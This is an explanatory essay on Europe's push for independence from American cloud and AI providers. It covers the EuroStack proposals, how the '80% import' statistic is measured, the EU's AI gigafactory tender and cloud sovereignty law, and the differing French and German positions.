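# The European case for independence from American AI and cloud computing

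## Europe's dependence on American technology and the EuroStack proposal

Since 2024 a loose group of European economists, technologists, companies and politicians has argued that Europe should own more of the computing it relies on. Many European ministries, hospitals and firms rent storage and processing power from American companies (cloud computing), work in American software and have begun to use American AI models. The group's best-known proposal is EuroStack, a plan to build European capacity at every layer of the "stack", the chain of interdependent technologies that runs from raw materials and chips through networks and cloud to software, data and AI. Two camps use the name, one around Francesca Bria, an innovation economist who led a report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and the other around Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who leads an initiative of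 European technology companies.

American suppliers are strongest near the top of the stack. In *EuroStack*, Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025) put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the European cloud market at almost 70%, and that of the largest European provider at 2%. A study for the European Parliament gives about the same figure for the three American companies and 13% for all European providers combined. Bria and colleagues put the combined share of Microsoft, Apple and Google in the European operating system market at over 90%.

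For AI, advocates cite Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who wrote in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 were American (Euronews, 2024). Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others build products on. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, the more exact split was 73% American and 15% Chinese. Bria and colleagues take their version of the figure from a 2023 German feasibility study, so it is old by the standards of AI. It also counts every model equally, regardless of how many people use it.

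Europe depends mostly on Asia for the lower layers of the stack, such as chips and raw materials. It consumes about 20% of the world's microchips but makes only 9%, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. The United States shares much of this problem. Independence from America is therefore a smaller project than independence at every layer, and EuroStack's advocates do not always distinguish the two.

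### What the 80% figure measures

The most frequently cited statistic is that Europe imports over 80% of its digital technology. Bria and colleagues cite Draghi for it, but it goes back at least to *Digital Industrial Policy for Europe* (Timmers, 2022), a study for the Brussels research centre CERRE that Intel, Qualcomm and Vodafone supported. Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official who later co-wrote the EuroStack report, wrote that European countries depended on foreign countries for over 80% of "digital products, services, infrastructures, and intellectual property". The European Commission (2023) and a European Parliament resolution of January 2026 repeated this almost word for word, and IAI, an Italian foreign-policy institute, quotes the resolution.

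Timmers was referring to an index from the University of Bonn. *Digital Autonomy?* (Mayer and Lu, 2022) scored 23 countries from 0 (no dependence on foreign digital technology) to 1 (complete dependence). The "over 80%" figure comes from the 2019 scores of the four EU members included: Italy (0.86), France (0.84), Germany (0.82) and Estonia (0.80).

The score is an average of three parts (hardware, software and patents), none of which is simply a share of imports. According to the methodology paper, *Digital Dependence Index* (2022), the Bonn researchers aimed to measure foreign suppliers' share of each country's demand. For trade, they had no data on total demand, so they divided imports by imports plus exports. In 2019 Germany imported $103.7 billion of digital goods and exported $73.2 billion, which gives 103.7 / (103.7 + 73.2) = 0.59. A country that imports and exports the same amount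 scores 0.5 on this formula, regardless of how much of the home market its own firms supply.

Half of the hardware and software scores comes from web traffic, measured by how many page views pass through foreign browsers, search engines, operating systems, social networks, phones and tablets. All the European countries score 0.98 on this measure. The patent part is the share of the world's new digital patents that went to applicants from other countries. Almost every country does badly on it, and even South Korea scores 0.87. The index's published weightings imply that Germany's patent score is about 0.96 and that its total would fall to roughly 0.75 without patents.

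Europe's score of 0.80 is limited evidence of dependence on American technology. It rests on 2019 data for four member states and counts any foreign supplier, including a Dutch company selling to Germany. In digital goods, Germany depends more on China than on the United States. The index does not separately measure cloud market share or AI models, the main subjects of the current argument. Europe's score is also typical, matching those of Japan and India and the average of all 23 countries. The United States is the outlier, at 0.47.

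Timmers added that dependence on the United States had grown over ten years for every country but China and South Korea. He seems to have misread the chart. With those two exceptions, the gap between each country's overall score and the American one grew, largely because the American score fell. Germany's and France's scores did not change between 2010 and 2019. The University of Bonn (2026) has announced that it is revamping the index.

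Europe's dependence is still real. The cloud shares directly measure a market, and Mayer and Lu put European countries' reliance on American platforms and devices at 0.83 to 0.89. Those numbers would give advocates better evidence of dependence on America than the 80% figure does.

### Three different fears

People on all sides of this debate say they want digital sovereignty, but they define it differently. Broadly, it is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to run and govern its digital systems without a foreign power being able to cut them off, inspect them or dictate terms. Timmers treats sovereignty as the end and strategic autonomy as the means, though he notes that people use the two terms interchangeably. He defines strategic autonomy as the control, capabilities and capacities to decide and act on the essentials of economy, society and democracy. For Bria and colleagues, the test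 is whether critical infrastructure falls under European jurisdiction. A European Parliament committee, in *MEPs' proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, prefers a more industrial than legal test, the capacity to design, develop and scale technology. Linåker, an expert interviewed by Euronews (2026), thinks sovereignty requires only knowing where the risks lie, not replacing every foreign product.

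Which definition one needs depends on which harm one fears.

The first concern is legal access to data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order US providers to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin, and the law settled that dispute against the company. A data centre in Frankfurt or Paris therefore gives no protection from such orders if an American company controls it.

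On 10 June 2025 a French Senate committee of inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data, held under public contracts, to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux, who was under oath, said he could not, and added that it had never happened. Advocates quote the first half of that answer far more often than the second. The testimony establishes that the legal exposure exists, but it is not evidence that Washington has used it against French public data.

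Encryption offers partial protection. If the customer alone holds the key, a provider under an American order can surrender only encrypted data. But most cloud services have to process the data, and they generally need it unencrypted to do so. Several member states have tried a compromise in which a European company runs a hyperscaler's technology and keeps control of security and encryption. According to heise online, Draghi called such arrangements Europe's "second-best option" because the core technology still comes from outside the EU. The European Parliament's *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (2025) is harsher about the hyperscalers' own "sovereign cloud" products, using the critics' term "sovereignty-washing" because ownership and legal control stay outside the EU.

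The second fear is a "kill switch", in which an American government orders companies to stop serving European users. Euronews cites hospitals and fighter jets as the examples that worry people. In the closest real case, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court. The case shows that sanctions on one person can affect office software at a European institution, but it falls short of a cutoff for a whole country.

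The third is economic and requires no hostile act. The European Parliament document estimates that about €264 billion a year, or 1.5% of EU GDP, goes to foreign cloud and software companies. Skills move abroad along with the money. Bria and colleagues report that EU firms account for 7% of the world's corporate research spending in software and internet technology, compared with 71% for American firms. They also report that nearly 30% of Europe's "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021.

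These fears call for different remedies. A European operator outside American jurisdiction addresses the first, even if it uses American-designed chips. Addressing the second requires being able to switch suppliers quickly, and a foreign open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run it) would be enough. Only the third requires Europeans to own and build the technology themselves. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from using evidence for the first fear to justify the remedy for the third.

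### The Bria report

Bria and colleagues aim at all three. They divide the stack into seven layers: critical resources, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud, software, and data with AI. They propose seven European components for these layers. EuroChips would build on RISC-V, an open standard for processor design that no single company owns. EuroConnect would cover networks, SmartEurope IoT connected devices, and SovereignCloud the cloud. EuroOS would include a digital identity wallet and the digital euro, DataCommons would let organisations exchange data, and SovereignAI would offer AI as a service. Raw materials, where dependence on China is heaviest, have a layer but no component of their own.

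The EuroStack proposal differs from an ordinary subsidy programme in its principles. It calls for open-source software in place of proprietary systems, and for a federation of many independent providers that work together through common standards, in place of the American model of one giant company. Under the proposal, data should be a common good, shared with safeguards for citizens. The proposal also states more than once that complete self-sufficiency is neither feasible nor desirable.

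Bria and colleagues report that three American firms hold nearly 70% of the cloud market and that no European firm holds more than 2%. They propose connecting existing European infrastructure rather than building a fourth hyperscaler. They would start with European cloud projects that already receive state aid, then add mid-sized data centres and public supercomputers adapted for AI work. The result would be one scalable service under European jurisdiction, with versions for health care, energy and manufacturing. A "Europe-first" rule would create demand by requiring public buyers to buy European unless a clear and objective assessment of the risks to autonomy justified an exception.

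This would solve the CLOUD Act problem for any service that moved across, but it is less clear that it would win customers who have a choice. Hyperscalers sell raw computing power along with hundreds of ready-made services that work together. A federation of smaller firms has to agree on every connection between their services, which Amazon can decide on its own. Scientific supercomputers run queued research jobs and would need to be adapted considerably before a hospital could rely on them at any hour.

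Bria and colleagues put the cost of EuroStack at €300 billion over ten years. Their summary gives a cost for only one part, an initial €10 billion for a proposed European Sovereign Tech Fund. That money would pay for demonstrators, early working versions of digital services chosen through open competition. Bria and colleagues also mention consolidating and aligning existing public and private efforts, so presumably a good part of the total is not new public money. Without a cost for each layer, it is hard to treat €300 billion as more than an order of magnitude. It averages €30 billion a year, which was the planned cost of a single Intel chip factory in Germany whose delay they mention.

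### Caffarra's industry initiative

The two camps were close at first. Bria, Caffarra and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, organized an event on European digital independence in Brussels in September 2024, and Caffarra helped review the Bria report. But the camps give different accounts of EuroStack's origin. Bria and colleagues write that Bria coined the name. Caffarra's side, which published a pitch paper in January 2025, describes later reports, including the Bertelsmann one, as having grown out of the original idea.

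On 14 March 2025 more than ninety organisations that backed the initiative sent the letter *European Industry Calls for Strong Commitment to Sovereign Digital Infrastructure* (2025) to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology. The signatories included Airbus, the software company Dassault Systèmes, the cloud providers OVHcloud, Ionos, Scaleway and Aruba, the encrypted-email company Proton, the chip designer SiPearl and many trade associations.

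The signatories' first demand was a formal requirement that the public sector "Buy European", which they define as sourcing from "European-led and assembled solutions", along with incentives to steer some private demand the same way. A cloud company must build a data centre before it can rent it out, and it can raise the capital more easily if it already has contracts. Research grants pay for prototypes but do not provide those contracts, and a ministry can still renew its American licence afterwards. The signatories list "suppression of local demand" and a focus on research over finished products among Europe's structural problems, and they expect firms to invest once orders are in sight.

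The signatories put subsidy second. They want a Sovereign Infrastructure Fund for the most capital-intensive layers, such as chips and quantum computing, with every funded project setting measurable targets for its effect on the market. They also ask for a certification scheme, voluntary for customers, that would mark cloud services as safe from non-EU laws that apply beyond their borders. They insist that they want to make room for European suppliers to compete, not to exclude foreign ones.

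They warn that at current rates Europe's reliance on non-European technology will be almost complete in less than three years. This claim deserves suspicion because they give no source for it, and the flat scores on the Bonn index do not suggest such rapid change, although those scores stop in 2019.

The two camps hardly differ on buying European; if anything, the Bria report states the rule more strictly. Both favour open standards, pooled resources and a public fund. They disagree about who should be in charge. The letter supports "industry's leadership in delivering, pooling and governing European infrastructure", while Bria and colleagues want an independent governance body of public and private stakeholders. They see the infrastructure as a public good that should also serve democratic and environmental ends, whereas the companies want pragmatic industrial policy and measure success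 in sales.

### Objections

ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, argues in *A Forward-Thinking Approach to Open Strategic Autonomy* that the EU has no critical dependencies on imports apart from a few products such as minerals and energy, and that mutual dependence protects both sides because each could hurt the other. Mayer and Lu's figures support the claim of mutual dependence only for digital goods traded with the United States, where they find dependence close to symmetrical. For digital goods traded with China, they score five European countries' dependence at 0.86 to 0.95 and China's dependence on those countries at 0.05 to 0.14. Dependence on platforms is just as one-sided, since American dependence on European platforms is zero. Europe has leverage elsewhere, for instance through the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML, but using it would mean a trade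 war across sectors.

Another worry is that preferring European suppliers makes technology worse or more expensive for its users. *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (Meyers, 2025) cites Draghi's argument that Europe's basic problem is low growth, which only better use of technology throughout the economy can fix. If so, a rule that steers buyers towards weaker tools would reduce dependence but worsen low growth. Advocates can answer that the obligation would apply to public bodies, not private firms. Public services would then bear the cost, and the letter does not say how much more a hospital should be willing to pay for a European bid. The EU has also signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which opens many public contracts to American bidders but makes an exception for security. That exception gives advocates a legal reason, as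 well as a rhetorical one, to talk about the kill switch. The Commission's draft cloud law of June 2026 would apply its strictest tier to sectors such as defence and health care.

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, and the German economist Aline Blankertz criticize the proposal from the other direction. They worry that public money and guaranteed contracts would enrich European companies that behave much as the American ones do. Rikap would rather have a stack under public and democratic control. Bria and colleagues list her among their contributing experts, so this is partly a disagreement among collaborators. The criticism applies more to the industry letter than to the report. The letter attaches no conditions on prices or profits, and nothing in it would stop a company from growing on European public contracts and then selling itself to an American buyer. Bria and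 colleagues do recognize that danger, and want their fund to prevent foreign takeovers like Google's purchase of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory.

Most of the signatories sell what they want governments to buy. Airbus and the travel-booking company GetYourGuide are among the few that are mainly customers. SAP and Siemens, two of Europe's largest industrial software companies, did not sign. Some contributors to the Bria report also have a commercial interest, as executives of the software companies Open-Xchange and OpenNebula Systems. Companies with such an interest may be right that their market is closed to them, but their claims about the quality of their products need checking by people who have tried to use them in a government ministry.

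Chamber of Progress, an American lobby group funded by large technology companies, put the cost of EuroStack at more than €5 trillion, over sixteen times the €300 billion estimated by Bria and colleagues. A sum that large makes sense only if Europe were to replace American suppliers more or less wholesale, which Bria and colleagues say they do not intend. Their own estimate may well be too low for EuroStack's seven layers. The two estimates cover different things, and a government could not use either to work out the cost of moving, say, its health records.

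The most awkward objection is that Europe has tried something similar. The German and French governments launched Gaia-X in 2019 and 2020 as the answer to American cloud dominance. Its members were to write common rules and labels, rather than build data centres, so that a customer could combine services from many providers and see which of them met European standards. The association admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Scaleway left in protest in 2021. Bria and colleagues attribute the project's troubles to competing national agendas, red tape, and a lack of scale and common vision.

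They and Caffarra's companies both think they have learned from Gaia-X, and on one point they have. Gaia-X gave nobody a reason to buy, and a procurement rule would. The other half of the plan, "pooling and federating" dispersed European providers through shared standards, is close to what Gaia-X set out to do, with many of the same firms. The national governments whose agendas hindered Gaia-X would also still place the orders.

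## The EU's AI gigafactories and cloud law

The European Commission is trying to use public money to create the demand that Gaia-X lacked. It is offering to buy computing time in advance from very large AI data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories, and it has proposed a law on how European a public body's cloud service has to be. By early December 2026, no gigafactory had a contract, and the law was still in early negotiations.

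### From AI factories to gigafactories

In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission planned at least 13 "AI factories", supercomputers adapted for AI that would serve researchers and start-ups, and up to five gigafactories large enough to train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and Europe had few places with that many. The Commission also wanted to at least triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

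The AI factories are well ahead of the gigafactories. There are now 19 AI factories in 16 countries, an investment of €2.6 billion, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together.

The Commission began with an informal call for interest in the gigafactories, which drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. In January 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/150, which allows EuroHPC JU to support gigafactories. By the time the formal tender opened on 30 July 2026, the Commission had raised the number of sites to as many as seven.

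EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require three of the seven gigafactories to have at least 100,000 "H100-equivalents", a measure of performance based on an Nvidia chip from 2022, and the other four to have at least 75,000. A newer chip counts as more than one H100, so the number of physical chips could be much lower. These rules are looser than those reported in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), which says each gigafactory is to have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips.

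### Who pays

A private consortium finances, builds and runs each site, which EuroHPC JU expects to cost at least €4–5 billion. The regulation lets the EU either pay part of the construction cost directly or promise to buy computing time once the site is running. The tender uses the second option, as the think tank Open Future explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Payments start when the site is ready to operate, at most 18 months after the contract is signed, and continue for five years. If a consortium never finishes its site, taxpayers owe it nothing for computing time, but the consortium has to borrow or raise all the money before the payments start.

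The EU's purchases may not exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing infrastructure, excluding land, buildings and electricity. The participating countries must contribute at least as much as the EU. Each site also has a fixed ceiling, which depends on its size and on two phases of construction.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, first phase (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
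| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU purchases, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU purchases, expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

If a consortium spends €4 billion on computing infrastructure, the 17% limit allows the EU to promise it €680 million. Seven such sites would need €4.76 billion from the EU. But a fixed ceiling limits each medium site to €500 million in total, so three large sites at €680 million and four medium ones at €500 million would receive €4.04 billion. To reach the full €5 billion that the EU has provisionally planned, each large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing infrastructure alone, which is more than the €4–5 billion EuroHPC JU gives as the minimum for a whole site.

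The EU has committed only €1 billion, all for the first phase. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the EU had not adopted when the tender opened. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* therefore describes the advertised total of €30 billion (up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private) as closer to a fundraising target than approved spending.

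If the later money never arrives, the seven sites could end up with only the first-phase minimum of 220,000 H100-equivalents in total, compared with 600,000 under the full plan. A medium gigafactory would then still provide useful capacity, but it would hardly be a new class of facility. It would be about as large as JUPITER, the German supercomputer that EuroHPC JU uses as its benchmark for the existing AI factories and estimates at around 24,000 H100-equivalents.

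### Bids and delays

EuroHPC JU first asked for bids by 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers is weak evidence of low interest, since three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for large contracts tend to submit late. On 5 November EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, and kept 3 December for large ones. The official reason, given in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), is that member states needed time to finish their national budget procedures, because a bid is ineligible unless the host country has formally committed its share.

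The known national offers vary. France has offered to host a site and plans to contribute €100 million, Le Monde Informatique reports. That would equal the EU's first-phase money for a medium site but only half of that for a large one. Portugal is preparing a bid for the port of Sines with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale and the energy-storage firm Skeleton have formed a group to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site, Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.

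German companies have been more hesitant. *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026) cites a Handelsblatt report that Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos have left a consortium led by the construction company Hochtief. Ionos had signed the March 2025 industry letter that asked for guaranteed public orders. The tender rules may have influenced the timing. With narrow exceptions, EuroHPC JU rejects a bid if the group's membership changes after the deadline, so a partner with doubts has to leave before it.

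According to its press release *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to open within 18 months, which would be around mid-2028. Bids for the four medium sites are now arriving as late as February, so those sites will probably open later.

### How independent the sites would be

The legal protections are fairly strong. Each consortium needs a coordinator under European control that leads the project in practice. The site must be in the EU, qualified staff must run its critical services from there, and operational data must stay under EU jurisdiction. EuroHPC JU forbids consortia from subcontracting core technical operations or data processing to entities in non-EU countries. These rules are aimed at the legal-access problem that the CLOUD Act creates, and they would solve much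 of it for a hospital or ministry that uses the site directly.

Companies from any OECD country, including the United States, can still join a consortium. EuroHPC JU says it admits them because the EU market might not fully supply what the sites need. Nscale, a British company, can therefore belong to the Nordic-Baltic group but cannot coordinate it.

The chips are a harder problem because they will still come from America, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to add European hardware in the second phase if it is mature and competitive by then, but does not require it. In the meantime, it gives higher marks to bids with the newest and fastest processors, which in practice favours American designs. It is stricter about software and expects a European-controlled system to be working within four years of opening.

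American chips do not expose a site's data to American authorities. An export ban would not switch off chips that the site already owns, but it could prevent repairs and expansion, and EuroHPC JU asks bidders how they would handle such disruptions. Dependence on American chips matters most for the economic argument, because much of the money spent on a European gigafactory would go to an American chip designer. The Commission argues that waiting would be worse. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen calls access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". A Commission report from June 2026, quoted by Associated Press, warns that European businesses and public authorities will otherwise keep relying on American AI providers.

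The exception for hyperscalers, the very large American cloud companies, is harder to reconcile with the programme's aim. EuroHPC JU allows them to become "anchor customers", which rent a large part of a site and resell it. They may run that part themselves, and the services they sell from it need not meet the site's general sovereignty conditions. The site must still screen final users across its entire capacity, and a public governance body must approve any access agreement with a foreign entity that raises security concerns.

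EuroHPC JU's reason for the exception is that a data centre with thousands of idle chips loses money quickly, and large cloud companies can fill it from the first day. Bidders that start with a few big customers must present a dated plan for bringing in more European ones. Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to make the sites viable will probably include those whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. The only answer I find in the tender is the promise to diversify later, and a consortium with a profitable long lease to Microsoft would have little reason to do so quickly.

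Whether the exception is necessary depends on how much computing Europeans would buy. In *Built for Purpose?*, the Bertelsmann Stiftung finds that only leading AI laboratories generate workloads as heavy as those the gigafactories are meant to attract, and that Europe has just one such laboratory, the French company Mistral. Mistral is also building its own data centres. The foundation therefore considers a single laboratory highly unlikely to keep a site busy, and suggests combining demand from many smaller customers.

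Deutsche Telekom opened an AI data centre in Munich in February 2026, and the first stage is already fully booked, with Siemens and Daimler Trucks among the users, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Telekom is spending almost another €250 million to double the number of chips, again from Nvidia. European-run computing therefore has European customers, even without a state subsidy. But the expanded centre will draw 20 megawatts, and a medium gigafactory has to be able to grow to 120. Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, has set conditions for building a gigafactory because he expects it to be used too little under the terms of the tender, as Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft*. Höttges is bargaining for better terms, which is a reason to discount his forecast somewhat, but he also knows better than most how much computing German industry is buying.

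### What counts as a sovereign cloud

For ordinary cloud services the Commission started with its own purchases. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 divides sovereignty into eight objectives:

- strategic control, including ownership and financing
- exposure to foreign law
- control over data and AI
- the ability to operate the service without the foreign vendor
- the supply chain
- openness of the technology
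- security
- environmental sustainability

A service receives a level from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full sovereignty) on each objective. The buyer sets minimum levels and rejects any bid that misses one. It then compares the remaining bids by weighted score. The supply chain counts for 20%; strategic control, operations and technology for 15% each; law, data and security for 10% each; and the environment for 5%.

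The minimum levels matter more than the score, because a provider with no marks for law and full marks for everything else would still score 90 out of 100. That result would be absurd for someone whose main worry is the CLOUD Act, and only a minimum level on the legal objective rules it out. The environmental criterion is odd for a different reason, since running a data centre on coal doesn't make it easier for the US government to shut down.

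According to *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the Commission awarded contracts in April 2026 to four consortia of mostly European providers and said it was satisfied with their quality and prices. This is modest but useful evidence against the objection that European suppliers are too weak or expensive to win public contracts. However, the Commission has a stake in the result, and it had designed the competition to reward sovereignty.

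The European Commission used the same criteria in the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which it proposed in June 2026 together with a second Chips Act and an open-source strategy. CADA would sort cloud services into four levels, based on requirements such as where data is stored and who controls the infrastructure. Level 1, for low-sensitivity data, would have few requirements and be open to American providers. The top level, for the most security-sensitive data, would exclude non-European providers entirely.

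CADA is therefore much narrower than the general "Buy European" rule that EuroStack's supporters want. Its effect on the market will depend on how much public data is assigned to each level. If ministries classify most of their email and case files as low-sensitivity, the hyperscalers could keep most of their current business. A strict classification would force many offices to switch providers and bear the costs of replacing software that staff use every day.

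Another part of CADA would speed up permits and ease investment for new data centres, without limiting who may build them. The European Pirate Party argues that this would strengthen the large American companies already on the market. The criticism seems fair to me on independence, since companies with capital and customers are best placed to use faster permits. It is weaker if the aim is more computing in Europe, which the Commission also wants. In early November 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament were still preparing their positions, so the levels could change considerably.

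### Whether Europe needs its own frontier models

The Commission first justified the gigafactories largely by the need to train frontier models. In her September 2025 State of the Union speech, Ursula von der Leyen said that "a European AI is essential for our future independence" and presented the gigafactories as places where start-ups could develop their next generation of models.

A year later, in her speech of 16 September 2026, von der Leyen changed her emphasis. She agreed with Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special adviser on industrial AI, who had recommended that Europe put less effort into competing with American and Chinese frontier models and more into using AI in its own industry. Ströbele Romero reports that she said Europeans need not develop the frontier technology themselves to gain the most value from it, and that Europe's advantage was high-quality data, which companies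 could use to make tailored industrial models. She still wanted European computing capacity, mainly for national security.

Snabe also chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial software and would profit from this strategy. His advice may still be right, because factories and hospitals can raise their productivity with a model that someone else trained, and a laboratory trying to match the American leaders would have to spend heavily on each new generation of models.

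The change weakens the argument for the gigafactories in their present form. Every bid must include at least one site with the equivalent of 75,000 H100 chips, a concentration that is most useful for training very large models. Companies that adapt existing models or run them for customers can often spread the work over smaller centres like the one in Munich. Open Future argues that building at this scale before the demand exists is a bet on what kind of AI Europe will develop. The tender was already open when von der Leyen gave her second speech, and its terms reflected the larger ambition.

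Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, makes a more sweeping case against building domestic alternatives. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he argues that countries which copy existing technology waste their money. He is criticizing a set of United Nations proposals and does not name Europe. If forty governments each pay for their own cloud and their own model, he reasons, they create forty companies selling the same thing in markets too small for any of them, while American firms move on to the next invention. He cites 5G, where the United States had no domestic maker of core network equipment, so American firms bought it from trusted allies and concentrated on the cloud, software and AI that run on top of it.

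The economic argument is persuasive against forty national copies but less so against one European effort, which would have a far larger home market. However, Europe tends to spread projects across its member states (seven gigafactories in at least seven countries), which is uncomfortably close to the duplication Helberg describes. The 5G example also supports the case for European independence more than he allows. The US government spent years removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from American networks because it did not trust China's government. It could do this because Nokia and Ericsson offered an alternative.

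The independence camp's reply is roughly that users without an alternative can be cut off, however good and cheap the foreign product is. European leaders expressed a similar worry to the Associated Press, that dependence on foreign technology could be "weaponized" against them. Helberg's answer is trade among partners who trust one another, but his opponents doubt that this trust exists.

However, the reply does not justify a European frontier laboratory, because an open-weight model on European-controlled computers could serve as the substitute even if it were somewhat behind the best models. Von der Leyen's 2026 position, which favours European computing but not a race for the frontier, is consistent with this reasoning. It becomes hard to defend if the substitute falls so far behind the best models that a company or an army could not do its work with it.

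## French and German arguments and the role of Mistral

France and Germany have the two largest economies in the EU, so any European alternative to American computing will depend heavily on their money and orders. Both governments now think Europe relies too much on American technology, but they still disagree about whether an American company that obeys European rules should lose a contract for being American.

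### France: prefer European suppliers

French President Emmanuel Macron presents dependence as a loss of political standing. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, he said Europe did not want to be the "client" of big American or Chinese providers and called this "a refusal of being a vassal", according to AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025). He proposed a stronger "European preference" as a remedy (AFP, 2025).

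Part of his argument is about fairness. heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* reports his complaint that only the EU fails to favour its own companies, and says he wants buyers to choose a European product wherever one exists. This argument does not depend on the CLOUD Act or on fear of a kill switch. It is also open to the usual objection to tit-for-tat in trade, that a country paying more for worse software mostly hurts itself.

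Macron made the industrial argument in August 2025. According to Agence Europe, he said that sovereignty also means having "the players and the industrial solutions" and that Europe was dependent in cloud computing. A European law forbidding a provider to hand over data would not give customers another provider to switch to.

His ministers are more selective. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, wants European preference in both procurement and regulation. He would keep some providers out of important functions, such as those in the financial market, but rejects a general exclusion of American companies, according to heise online's *European Digital Summit*. Anne Le Hénanff, the digital minister, has said complete autonomy in digital services is not feasible for now and Europe must decide what it does not want to depend on, according to Sun Media's *歐盟推數位主權斥資數百億美元 難擺脫矽谷巨頭掌控* (2026). Numeum,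 the association of French technology suppliers, asks for more. It wants limits on the effect of foreign laws in Europe, and European preference in private as well as public buying "where quality solutions exist".

### Germany: keep a choice

Germany was long reluctant to embrace digital sovereignty, as the French think tank Institut Montaigne notes. Chancellor Friedrich Merz changed the tone in September 2025, when he said that Germany depended far too much on American software and that the United States had changed permanently, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says Europe still far too dependent on software from US* (2025). The main change was in his trust in Washington, since American companies already dominated the German market and the CLOUD Act was seven years old.

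Two months later in Berlin, Merz promised that the state would act as an "anchor customer" for European suppliers, meaning a large and reliable early buyer. He also told companies to consider who holds the "master key" to the software they buy. But he wanted sovereignty only "where achievable" and did not want to exclude anyone who follows the rules. According to heise online, he did not reject "Buy European" clauses, which was a real concession for a German chancellor.

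Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, defends the German position by arguing that the core of digital sovereignty is having a real choice. A ministry could meet that test while still buying from Microsoft, provided it could leave. Under Macron's rule, the same ministry would have to buy the European product if an adequate one existed. The two positions are closer than they look, because a European competitor that never wins a contract will not survive until someone needs it. Merz concedes this with his idea of the state as an anchor customer, but it is unclear how much the German state would have to buy to keep the choice real.

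Concern about trade with the United States holds Germany back. The coalition agreement provides for a levy on digital platforms, but Merz said in Berlin that once his government had settled on a design, it would have to consider how the United States might react. Blankertz (2025) points out in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage* that the government had celebrated a €5.5 billion Google investment in German data centres only days before the summit. Celebrating that investment contradicts the goal of sovereignty if sovereignty means European ownership, but it is consistent with Wildberger's definition as long as the state's own data can be moved elsewhere.

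Merz closely ties technological independence to manufacturing in his May 2026 speech to the electrical and digital industry, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie (ZVEI)* (Merz, 2026). He calls microelectronics the basis of technological sovereignty and wants "reliable partnerships" with countries such as Brazil and India to reduce dependence. He boasts of having helped to exempt machines from most of the EU's AI Act. To show that German companies hold valuable data, he cites Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which Macron probably would not do.

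German companies are at least sympathetic. In a survey of 605 firms by the digital industry association Bitkom (2025), 94% agreed that Germany urgently needed to strengthen its digital sovereignty, and 62% that Europe needed its own hyperscalers. But agreeing did not commit firms to anything, and the result does not show how many would pay more or accept fewer features.

### The Berlin summit and the joint definition

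The two governments organized the November summit together, and nearly all member states sent delegations, according to the Council of the EU's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). The summit produced the EU member states' legally non-binding *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). The signatories want to protect Europe's "most sensitive data" from non-European laws, which is the French concern, and to manage dependencies according to risk, which is the German one. They reject both protectionism and self-sufficiency. On procurement, they say only that policy "can also include" targeted public buying from EU suppliers.

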